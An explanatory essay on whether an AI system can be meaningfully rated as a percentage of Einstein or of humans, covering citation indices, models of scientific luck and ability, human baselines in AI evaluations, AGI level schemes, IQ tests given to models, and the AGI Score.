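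There is no sign that Landau counted anything to get these ranks. They record his own judgement, and even people he praised could disagree with it. Ginzburg once told Richard Feynman that Landau considered Feynman's results more important than his own. Feynman was embarrassed and insisted that Landau was wrong.

Asking more people reduces the influence of one person's taste, but it doesn't produce a unit. Physics World's *Newton tops PhysicsWeb poll* compares two surveys on the greatest physicists. Newton won the website's poll and Einstein won the magazine's. The website's poll gave five points to a voter's first choice and four to the second. A voter who put Einstein first and Newton second therefore gave Newton 80 percent as many points as Einstein, however far apart the voter thought they were.

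### Papers and citations

Einstein's publication count can serve as a unit on a ratio scale, but that scale measures publications, not greatness. Wang and Barabási credit Einstein with 248 publications. Peter Higgs, who predicted the Higgs boson, had published 25 by the age of 84, or 10 percent of Einstein's total. Gregor Mendel, with seven, reached 3 percent, and the mathematician Paul Erdős, with 1,475, reached 595 percent.

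Scientists' output is also very unequal. In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the papers of 6,891 authors in a chemistry index and found that the number of authors with N papers falls roughly as 1/N², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and one with ten. William Shockley, who found similar inequality in laboratories, suggested that publishing a paper requires about eight steps, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it and knowing when to stop. If a scientist's output is proportional to the product of their chances at each step, someone who is twice as likely to succeed at three of the steps publishes eight times as much.

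In the same model, a scientist who is three-quarters as good as Einstein at each of the eight steps would produce 0.75 to the eighth power, or 10 percent, of his output. That scientist could then count as "10 percent of an Einstein" by output or "75 percent of an Einstein" by skill.

Citations are supposed to measure how much a paper mattered. The most common citation measure for individuals is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each and the rest have no more than 20. According to a letter in Physics Today's *On the value of author indices*, Einstein's h-index was 50, compared with 44 for Dirac, 32 for Fermi, 30 for Heisenberg and 26 for Schrödinger.

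The astrophysicist Richard Gott preferred a different measure, the E-index, and defined its unit in Physics Today's *A new index for measuring scientists' output*. One milli-Einstein is 71.4 citations, so Einstein scores 1,000. The index averages two citation counts, one that credits only first authors and one that divides the credit among all authors. It then adds the number of times a scientist's surname appears in titles and abstracts, because physicists often mention a famous result without citing the original paper.

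The table converts both indices, and Landau's ranks, into percentages of Einstein:

| Physicist | h-index | E-index | Landau's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 64% | 128% | 32% |
| Schrödinger | 52% | 50% | 32% |
| Heisenberg | 60% | 42% | 32% |
| Landau | not given | 66% | 3% |

Einstein's score is 1.6 times Fermi's on the h-index but only 0.8 times Fermi's on the E-index. A likely reason is that physicists constantly write "Fermi surface" and "Fermi level". Landau scores about twenty times higher on Gott's index than he rated himself. The h-index ignores any citations a paper gets beyond the number it needs to count toward the index. Higgs has an h-index of 8 in the database that Wang and Barabási use, below the roughly 12 that Hirsch suggested as typical for a physicist getting tenure.

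The size of the unit also varies, because Einstein's h-index depends on when and how it is calculated. It was 20 when he died in 1955 and had reached 50 by the time of the exchange in Physics Today. In the database used by Wang and Barabási, it is 67. Another letter in Physics Today adjusts for scientists citing fewer papers in his day and puts it at 139. A physicist with an h-index of 20 today could therefore have anywhere from 14 to 100 percent of Einstein's h-index, depending on which figure is used.

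### Ability and luck

A better unit would be the part of a scientist's record that is due to the scientist rather than to luck. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to separate the two in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They studied 2,887 physicists with publishing careers of at least 20 years and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career.

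Their model treats the impact of a paper as a product:

impact = Q × p.

Here p is the potential of the project, which the scientist draws at random from the same distribution as everyone else, and Q is a factor specific to the scientist. One lucky paper hardly changes Q, because Q depends on the average of the logarithms of all the scientist's citation counts. In the researchers' example, three physicists who had each published about 100 papers had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. The third value is 15 percent of the first, which in this model means that the third physicist would get 15 percent as many citations as the first from the same project.

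Most of the variation between papers is nevertheless luck. On a logarithmic scale, the variance is 0.93 for p and 0.21 for Q, so luck accounts for about 82 percent of the total. If all we know about a scientist is that one of their papers got 1,000 times the typical number of citations, the best estimate from these variances is that their Q is about 3.6 times the typical value and that the project was about 280 times as promising as usual. Einstein had several great papers, which would raise the estimate of his Q considerably, but a single highly cited paper is a poor measure of its author.

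Q comes closer to a usable unit than anything else in this literature. It identified Nobel Prize-winning physicists better than the h-index or total citations. But Sinatra and colleagues do not report a Q for Einstein. Their main sample comes from the Physical Review journals, and he published his 1905 papers in the German *Annalen der Physik*. They also acknowledge that Q may reflect a scientist's education, institution or field as well as ability.

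Others doubt that Q reflects ability at all. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which scientists cite a few random papers and copy some of their references. The original model cannot reproduce the differences between physicists, but the article argues that an upgraded version can, without including talent. Talent may still contribute to Q, but this objection means that the citation pattern alone cannot determine how much, and a unit of ability requires knowing that.

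### Who else was close to relativity

Historians sometimes judge a discovery by how long it would have taken someone else to make it. This waiting time is appealing as the basis for a unit because it has a ratio scale, where zero means someone else already had the result. But the waiting time for Einstein's work varies enormously from one piece to another.

Einstein's papers on statistical mechanics from 1902 to 1904 score close to zero when measured by what they added to physics. Josiah Willard Gibbs had published a more complete treatment in a book in March 1902, three months before Einstein submitted the first paper. Einstein said he hadn't known the book, and in 1911 he wrote that he would not have published the papers if he had. *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (Giacomini, 2026) shows that a copy reached the university library in Basel on April 10, 1902, but finds no proof that Einstein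 read it. If he worked independently, the papers are still strong evidence of his capability.

Others were also close to special relativity. In 1904 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published the equations that relate measurements made by observers moving relative to each other, though he kept the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. That September the French mathematician Henri Poincaré stated the principle of relativity in a lecture in Saint Louis, that the laws of physics are the same for an observer at rest and for one in uniform motion. He also suggested a new mechanics in which nothing could exceed the speed of light. *Henri Poincaré's Saint Louis Lecture of 1904* (Giacomini, 2026) traces four printed versions that were in circulation before Einstein submitted his paper at the end of June 1905. Mathematicians in Göttingen had discussed the lecture in January 1905.

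Einstein derived the equations from two general principles and dropped the ether as unnecessary. It is hard to say how long that would have taken without him. Poincaré had most of the mathematics, but he still spoke of the ether and of "true" time, and some physicists might have gone on doing so for years.

The wait could also have ended much earlier. The physicist Frederick Lindemann used to say that scientists could have reached relativity "by pure logic soon after Isaac Newton". de Lange and Raab (2026), in *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism*, work out how. They start with the everyday rule for positions measured from something moving at speed v, which is x′ = x − vt, and stop assuming that all observers agree on lengths. They allow a factor γ that depends only on the speed, and they require the rule to have the same form for both observers:

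x′ = γ(x − vt) and x = γ(x′ + vt′).

Solving the two equations for t′ shows that the observers' clocks must also disagree, unless γ is 1. A further argument about adding speeds gives γ = 1/√(1 − v²/V²), where V is a speed that is the same for everyone. If V is infinite, the equations reduce to the everyday rule. Hippolyte Fizeau's 1851 measurements of light in flowing water imply that V is the speed of light.

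All the ingredients were therefore available 54 years before Einstein's paper. It seems fairer to count this in his favor, since nobody put them together in half a century, than to discount his contribution because the algebra is easy. The derivation is simple for people who already know the result, and Vladimir von Ignatowsky, the first to publish one like it, did so in 1910, after Einstein had shown what to look for. De Lange and Raab think it pointless to speculate about whether someone should have had the motive earlier.

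General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives the widest range. The mathematician David Hilbert presented his own version of its equations on November 20, 1915, five days before Einstein presented the final form of his. Historians still argue about what Hilbert's first version contained, because the surviving printer's proofs differ from the published paper and part of a page is missing. Hilbert's progress suggests that the theory would have been finished with little delay if Einstein had died in the autumn of 1915. But it is weak evidence of how long the theory would have taken if Einstein had never lived, because Hilbert was working from ideas that Einstein had explained in lectures at Göttingen that summer.

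Einstein's collaborator Leopold Infeld recalled decades later that Einstein thought special relativity would soon have come without him, but doubted whether anyone else would yet have found general relativity. Suppose he saved physics 5 years on the first and between 5 and 50 on the second. Another scientist who saved physics 5 years would then be between 9 and 50 percent of an Einstein. No evidence could narrow that range much, because nobody can observe how physics would have developed without him.

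### The Einstein of 1905, 1915 or 1940

A percentage of Einstein is also unclear without a date, because his scientific success varied over his life. By early 1902, all his applications for university assistantships had failed, he had withdrawn his doctoral thesis, and he was giving private lessons in Bern. Three years later he published his papers on light quanta, Brownian motion and special relativity. By 1915 he had spent eight years on general relativity, including a long stretch on equations that turned out to be wrong. In 1940 he was at Princeton, looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that he never found.

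Whether these were four levels of ability or one depends on the model. Sinatra and colleagues found that Q stays roughly constant through most physicists' careers, so the barren years would reflect luck and output rather than declining ability. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modifies their model so that a person's level rises for part of a career and then falls back. In that version, 1905 could be the start of a streak, and a unit based on that year would be bigger than one based on 1940.

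Einstein's citation counts are highest for work that few people associate with him. According to Wang and Barabási, his most-cited paper is the one from 1935 in which he and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. He was 56, and many younger physicists thought he had lost touch with the field. His 1905 paper on special relativity comes third, and his work on general relativity isn't in the top three.

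Choosing a date doesn't specify Einstein's working conditions either. He had Grossmann for the geometry, his friend Michele Besso to argue with, and a former classmate, Jakob Ehrat, who got him books from the library in Zurich. An AI company would have to say whether its system was matching Einstein working alone or Einstein with his friends and their libraries, because the same system can score very differently with and without tools.

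### A sample of one

A single example can define a unit. From 1889 to 2019, one metal cylinder in a vault near Paris defined the kilogram. Metrologists could compare copies with it and check how far their masses had drifted apart. But nobody can test Einstein on a new physics problem or on any of the questions in a modern AI benchmark.

A measure of capability usually has to report a probability of success, and a single career is also weak evidence of that. Testers can run an AI system a hundred times on the same problem and count how often it succeeds. Einstein attempted general relativity once and succeeded. By the standard 95 percent confidence interval, one success in one attempt is compatible with a chance of success anywhere from 2.5 to 100 percent. Even that interval overstates the evidence, because it assumes that somebody chose Einstein before knowing the result. People chose him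 as the standard of genius because he succeeded, and they have mostly forgotten the physicists of similar ability who picked a problem that didn't work out.

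## Comparing AI with a population instead of one person

Comparing AI with a population avoids several of the problems of comparing it with Einstein. Researchers can give thousands of living people the same questions as an AI system, repeat the test a year later, and report the share of people the system outscored. That share is a rank, so researchers don't have to decide how much cleverer one person is than another.

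Comparing AI with a population requires deciding which people to count. Google describes AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) points out that "humans" in such definitions could mean the best person at each task, a randomly selected person or an average of all humanity. The reference population is the group whose results are used to interpret a score. The people who take the test are usually a small and not very typical part of that group.

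### What a sound human baseline needs

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines in AI evaluations. They found that researchers had used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, given people and models different sets of questions, and reported no uncertainty. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, describes these faults as pervasive.

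McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the same review for two more faults: claims that a model is "above human average" without saying which humans, and human tests that researchers shortened to save money. They propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A company that follows it states how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them. It also reports their scores with the uncertainty, any differences from the AI's test, and the time, resources and incentives they had. The standard covers only reporting, so a company could meet it with a poor baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The reports included many of the details inconsistently, and all three omitted a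 few.

How a human comparison group is recruited matters as much as its size. For *PICon* (2026), a test of how consistently AI systems keep up an assigned persona, researchers recruited 63 people by snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. They recruited in five waves and stopped when the average scores had settled. This is a sensible way to check that the sample is large enough, but it can't show whether the sample is skewed. Acquaintances tend to resemble each other, so the average can settle on a value that doesn't hold for the wider population. The researchers acknowledge that their sample leaned towards South Koreans.

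People and models should also do the same tasks under the same conditions. *GAIN* (2026) tests whether language models comply with a norm, deviate from it or escalate the decision. People and models got identical instructions for all 1,200 scenarios. The only difference was that people pressed buttons while models wrote their choice in a structured format. Seven people judged each scenario, for a total of 8,400 human decisions. The study also included dummy scenarios with instructions to pick a particular option, to catch participants who weren't reading.

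The number of attempts is another condition that is easy to overlook. Evaluators sometimes let a model try a question several times and count only its best answer. A model with a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt will get 97 percent of such questions right with five attempts, while an equally able person with one attempt will get 50 percent.

Incentives affect people more than they affect models, because bored participants guess. *General Social Agents* (2025), a study of how well AI models predict human choices in games, paid a bonus to a random 1 percent of its participants, at one dollar for each point they had earned. A player with 20 points therefore had an expected bonus of 20 cents, which is only a small incentive to think hard. The study recruited 4,500 online workers and kept 4,249 after removing those who failed an attention check, ran out of time or gave invalid answers.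 It registered these exclusion rules in advance, because otherwise researchers could raise or lower a human baseline by deciding afterwards whose results to discard.

Time limits can change what a test measures. The UK Biobank, a large British health study, gives participants two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions, or about nine seconds each. Some people who run out of time could have answered the remaining questions correctly. A model that answers all 13 within the limit may be faster than those people without being better at reasoning, so a fair report would include people's scores with more time.

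A baseline needs a measure of uncertainty, and much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of people. *HugAgent* (2025), which tests how well a model can infer a particular person's beliefs, estimated it by resampling. The researchers drew 54 people at random from their 54 participants, allowing repeats, recalculated every score, and did this 1,000 times. In predicting how a person's beliefs would change, the highest plausible score for any model was 72.7 and the lowest plausible human score was 80.9, so the human lead was clear. In inferring what a person currently believes, the ranges overlapped, and the researchers claimed no difference. They also warn that the human range comes from only 13 people who retook the test two weeks later, so it is not quite the same kind of range as the models'.

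Two scores can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap. In a made-up example from McCaslin and colleagues, a group of 15 experts averages 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3, and a model scores 47.3 percent, with an interval from 42.1 to 52.5. The intervals overlap slightly, but if the two errors are independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 26 points. The experts are therefore probably better, though 15 people are too few to estimate the difference precisely.

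Estimating a model's rank within a population precisely requires a large sample. Suppose someone tested Kevin Weil's remark that OpenAI's models are better than 90 percent of graduate students, and a model outscored 27 of 30 students. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of graduate students it would outscore would run from 74 to 98 percent. If the model outscored 900 of 1,000 students, the interval would run from 88 to 92 percent.

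### Levels of AGI

The best-known ranking scheme comes from Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). It sorts AI systems by performance and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

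| Level | Minimum performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

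In September 2023 they classed ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI, because the models were Competent at only a few things, such as short essays and simple coding. That judgement is now out of date, but the thresholds are still in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for AI agents, lists them unchanged.

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a tester would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This prevents a system from ranking high just by outperforming people who have never tried the task. But the result then depends on how the tester defines "skilled". A chess program at the 90th percentile of everyone who knows the rules might be below the median of tournament players.

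Morris and colleagues defined levels for describing AI performance but did not propose a benchmark to measure it. They left open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high and probably below 100 percent. Weil's claim would put OpenAI's models at level 3 if graduate students count as the skilled adults.

The scheme is also coarse at the top. In a field of 100,000 physicists, level 4 would range from the thousandth best to the second best. That field's Einstein would be less than one percentile point above the thousandth-best physicist.

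### DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026 DeepMind published a more detailed proposal for testing, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. The last two combine several of the others.

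In the proposed procedure, testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public and that an independent party has checked. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. This produces ten percentiles instead of a single number, so the results could show that a system is at the 99th percentile in reasoning but the 20th in learning.

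The proposed sample represents adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because real-world work draws on knowledge that people develop through education. The choice is reasonable, but it changes the percentiles. Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults have this much education and a system outscores half of them. If it also outscores everyone with less schooling, it is at the 50th percentile of the proposed sample and the 70th percentile of all adults. *A Definition of AGI* instead uses a well-educated adult as the reference point for its "AGI Score".

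Equal access to tools is hard to arrange. If a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Without the tools, the test would measure memory, but the result would no longer describe the system people use. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give people the same tools. Morris and colleagues had earlier made a related point about self-driving cars, which are more usefully compared with drivers who have modern safety technology, because those are the drivers they would replace.

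The framework is still a plan. Its example profiles describe hypothetical systems, and about half of the faculties lack good tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Even a finished version would have trouble measuring genius. Burnell and colleagues write that a practical sample of people is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

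### A scale for the whole world

Percentiles from tests taken by different groups of people can't be compared. The 90th percentile of 15-year-old pupils may be a very different level of ability from the 90th percentile of British adults. Romero and colleagues try to solve this by placing every question on a scale for the world population, without testing that population.

The first step is to rate what each question demands on 18 scales from an earlier framework called ADeLe. The scales cover demands such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and five kinds of knowledge. One scale, volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need for the task. A language model rates each question on every scale from 0 to 5 or more, following published descriptions of the levels. The ratings do not depend on who gets the question right.

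Next, the researchers collect questions with known human results. Their sources include the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the UK Biobank's reasoning test, and ICAR, a public-domain alternative to commercial intelligence tests. None of the groups who took these tests is representative of the world's population. In the original ICAR sample of nearly 97,000 people, for example, the average age was 26 and about three-quarters lived in the United States.

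The researchers then ask language models to estimate how people worldwide would have done. One PISA question is to find the walking speed of a man whose steps are 0.80 meters long, using the formula n/P = 140, where n is steps per minute and P is step length in meters. He takes 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 meters a minute, or about 5.4 kilometers an hour. Of the pupils who took the test, 19 percent got it right. The researchers give a language model this question, the 19 percent figure and a description of the pupils. They then ask it to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen person anywhere in the world would answer correctly, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and other factors. They put such questions to five models in 27 different wordings.

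The last step turns the estimated success rate p into a level:

L = −log_B(p).

B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 1 person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that 1 in 100 can answer is at level 2. ADeLe assumed a base of about 10 for all its scales. To check this, Romero and colleagues took, for each demand, the questions on which that demand had the highest rating, plotted their estimated difficulty against their rated level, and fitted a straight line. A slope of m gives a base of 10^m.

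The bases were very different. The table gives the share of the world population that would succeed at level 5, calculated first from the base alone, as in the formula for L, and then from the full fitted line, which includes an intercept.

| Demand | Base | Level 5, from the base alone | Level 5, from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 2.8 million |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 3,450 | 1 in 7,100 |
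| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 47 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 89 |

The base alone implies that about 2.3 million people in a world of 8 billion would reach level 5 in knowledge, but only about 240 would reach it in volume, making level 5 in volume almost 10,000 times rarer. The fitted lines reduce that factor to about 400, which is still large. This is the paper's most useful result because it shows that equal ratings on different scales don't necessarily mean equal rarity among people.

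The figures themselves are much less reliable. No group in the data is large enough to be expected to include even one person who performs at a one-in-34-million level, so the estimate for volume extrapolates far beyond anything researchers observed. The estimate for spatial reasoning is hard to believe, because the fitted line implies that only about 3 percent of the world could solve an easy spatial question at level 1 and about 1 percent could solve one at level 5.

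Guessing is also a problem, because people who guess on a four-option question are right 25 percent of the time, which corresponds to level 0.6 with a base of 10. Unless the wrong options are unusually tempting, such questions can't provide evidence about what only one person in 1,000 can do.

### Can language models stand in for the world?

Nobody knows how the world population would do on these questions, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. They gave a language model the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to estimate the rate for everyone who took the test.

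On ICAR, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. The subgroup's own rate would have been off by about 7 points, so the models' adjustments helped. On TIMSS, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and the subgroup's own rate by about 13, so adjusting was no better than leaving the rate alone. The unadjusted rates also tracked the true rates more closely, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the models' estimates.

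On TIMSS, the correlation between estimates and results was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue from this pattern that the method gets predictably worse, rather than failing at random, as cultural distance from the models' training data grows. A method for estimating the world's results needs to work above all outside the English-speaking countries, where most people live.

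Using a subgroup to estimate the results of everyone who took a test is also easier than using the test-takers to estimate the results of the world. The subgroup is part of the group that the model has to estimate, and everyone in both groups chose or was eligible to take the test. For the harder step, the language models gave different estimates. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's world estimates differed from the sample's results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's by 34 points. There are no results from a world sample to show which is closer.

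The argument for using language models to make these estimates is that testing a representative sample of humanity would take enormous effort, and openly available results for individual questions, with details about the people who answered, are rare. The estimates take little effort to produce, anyone can repeat them, and researchers can correct them as better data come in. They could be a good way to decide which populations to test next, but they are weak support for a public claim that a system performs at the level of one person in a million.

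### Whether the levels form a ratio scale

Romero and colleagues describe their levels as a ratio scale, which would make percentages meaningful. This description has some support, because level 0 has a definite meaning (everyone succeeds) and changing the base multiplies every level by the same number.

The zero depends on the population, so the ratio between two levels does too. Suppose 1 percent of the world can answer one question and 0.01 percent can answer another. With a base of 10, the questions are at levels 2 and 4, so the first level is 50 percent of the second. Now suppose the reference population is university graduates, and they are ten times as likely to answer each question. The levels become 1 and 3, so the first is 33 percent of the second. Ratios between temperatures also change when Celsius is converted to Fahrenheit, because the two scales have different zeros.

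Even if the world population is treated as a fixed choice, like the length of the meter, the percentage still depends on the decision to use a logarithm, as with Elo ratings. Answering the level 4 question is 100 times as rare as answering the level 2 question, so the easier question is at 50 percent of the harder one by level but at 1 percent by rarity. Neither figure measures how able a person who can answer only the easier question is compared with someone who can answer both. The scale measures how few people succeed at something. That share is useful to know, and a claim is clearer when it states the share directly, as in "this system answers questions that only 1 person in 1,000 can answer."

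The comparison group is the world population, which includes babies and people with severe cognitive decline, as the paper's ethics statement acknowledges. Its average may therefore be easier to beat than that of healthy, educated adults. Including everyone also means that no question can be exactly at level 0.

### How many people it takes to find one exceptional person

All of these methods run short of data at the top, and the reason is simple arithmetic. If a fraction p of the population has some level of ability, a random sample of n people will include at least one of them with probability

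1 − (1 − p)^n.

Setting this to 95 percent gives a sample size of about 3 divided by p:

| Ability found in | People needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 31,600 (IQ 160) | about 95,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |

One person at the 1-in-10,000 level is a weak baseline, because a single result doesn't show what people at that level usually score. Ten would be better, but a sample would need about 100,000 people to include ten on average.

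The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude about level 5 in Levels of AGI, which requires outperforming 100 percent of humans. If a system beats all 1,000 people in a random sample, the data are still compatible with 0.3 percent of the population being better, or 24 million people in a world of 8 billion.

A large sample doesn't help if the test is too easy or too short. About 168,000 people took the UK Biobank's reasoning test when they joined the study, and a group that size should include about 17 people with 1-in-10,000 ability. But the test has 13 questions and only 14 possible scores, so it can't distinguish those 17 from everyone else who got all or nearly all of them right.

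Testers who want to compare AI with the best people can search for exceptional people instead of relying on a random sample to include them. Chess tournaments have done this for more than a century, so a program that beats the world champion is a convincing case of superhuman play even though nobody sampled the public. Mathematics contests do something similar for young people. Selecting people this way makes their rank in the population uncertain, because a contest winner is the best of those who entered, and many able people never enter. Physics has no contest for inventing theories, so the nearest substitute for a baseline is a group of recognized experts, and people disagree about who belongs in it.

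### IQ tests given to AI models

An IQ test appears to solve the baseline problem because its publisher has already tested a large, carefully chosen sample of people. Anyone can give the questions to a model and look up how its score compares. A model that gets as many points as a person with an IQ of 130 has outscored about 98 percent of the population on that test.

That statement is correct, but people care about IQ because it predicts other things. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a psychologist who knows somebody's score can make a fair guess about how they will cope with unfamiliar problems. The evidence for this comes entirely from people. Psychologists normally check whether a test measures the same ability in two groups before they compare the groups' scores, for instance when they translate it into another language. Morris and colleagues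 call for the same check with AI, warning that many psychometric tests may not measure in computers what they measure in people.

Many IQ tests, for example, include digit span, in which the examiner reads out a series of digits and the person repeats them. Most adults manage about seven, and the score reflects how much they can hold in mind while doing something with it. A language model has the digits in its input and can copy out hundreds. It would get full marks, but the tester would learn almost nothing about how well it can keep track of a complicated problem.

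Among people with similar schooling, a high score on vocabulary questions suggests skill at working out what words mean from limited reading. A language model has processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, including dictionaries, so its score is poor evidence of that skill.

Reasoning puzzles are less vulnerable, but only if they are new to the model. Training data contains many puzzles like "What number comes next in 1, 3, 5, 7?", and ICAR's questions are public. Test publishers keep their questions secret because coaching people on them would raise their scores without improving their reasoning.

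However, Romero and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems, like people, fail more often as questions get harder, provided that the researchers have a good measure of difficulty. This suggests that a human scale of difficulty can provide some information about models. It does not show that a score of 130 means the same for a model as for a person, because a model could follow the general trend and still fail easy questions that nobody with an IQ of 130 would miss.

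The estimate of about 155 for GPT-4 has this problem too, and it falls in a range where norming samples include hardly anyone. Researchers could check whether such scores mean anything for AI by giving IQ tests to many different models and measuring how well the scores predict results on unrelated tasks that none of the models has seen.

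## Combining many abilities into one score

An IQ score combines results from several kinds of question, and the test's designers decide how much each kind counts. Anyone who gives an AI system a single score has to make the same decision, and it can change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose system A scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in memory, while system B scores 60 in both. B leads by 60 to 55 if the two abilities count equally, but A leads by 72.5 to 60 if mathematics makes up three quarters of the score.

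| Way of combining the scores | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 55 | 60 | B |
| 70% mathematics, 30% memory | 69 | 60 | A |
| Geometric mean | 42 | 60 | B |

With 70/30 weights, A gets 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69. The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives a lower result than a simple average when the scores differ. A system with zero in memory would get zero overall, however good it was at mathematics.

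With a weighted average, the two systems tie when mathematics counts for 4/7 of the total, or about 57 percent. An engineering firm might reasonably choose a higher weight and a call center a lower one. Test results can't show which weight is right, because that depends on what the system is for. The ranking is the same under every weighting only if one system is at least as good as the other at everything.

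Counting correct answers still weights each ability by its number of questions. On a test with 80 mathematics questions and 20 memory questions, mathematics has a weight of 80 percent, whether or not anyone chose it.

### The AGI Score

The AGI Score comes closer than any other published measure to rating an AI as a percentage of a human. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than 30 co-authors proposed it in October 2025 in *A Definition of AGI*. A system scores 100 percent, and counts as AGI, if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

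Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For over a century, researchers have given people many mental tests and looked at which results rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. CHC theory arranges these patterns in three layers. The bottom layer has dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list in order. The middle layer has broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized knowledge (what a person has learned). The top layer is general intelligence. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

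Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explaining the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
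| Working memory | Reversing a list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing ideas quickly, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
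| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Graders use the best tests available for each task, not a fixed set of questions, and judge whether the system can do it, so two careful graders may arrive at different totals. They also have to accept the weights within each domain. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Fluency, which includes listing palindromes and thinking of ways to call someone irrational, is worth 6 points.

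In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so its score of 57 percent does not indicate how current systems would score.

### What 50 percent means

A system that scores 50 percent has earned half the points on this list. It could earn them with full marks in five of the ten domains and zero in the rest, or with half marks in all ten.

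GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every domain, so it would score at least as high under any weights. But its score of 57 percent depends heavily on the weights chosen. GPT-5 would score 32 percent if long-term memory storage counted for half of the total and the other domains shared the rest equally, and 97 percent if only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted.

The 30-point gap between the two models also doesn't entirely reflect better thinking. Twelve of the points come from tasks with images or sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not handle at all. Similarly, a blind professor might miss all 10 points for visual processing and another 4 for visual working memory. She would then score at most 86 percent, but that wouldn't mean she has 86 percent of an educated adult's mind.

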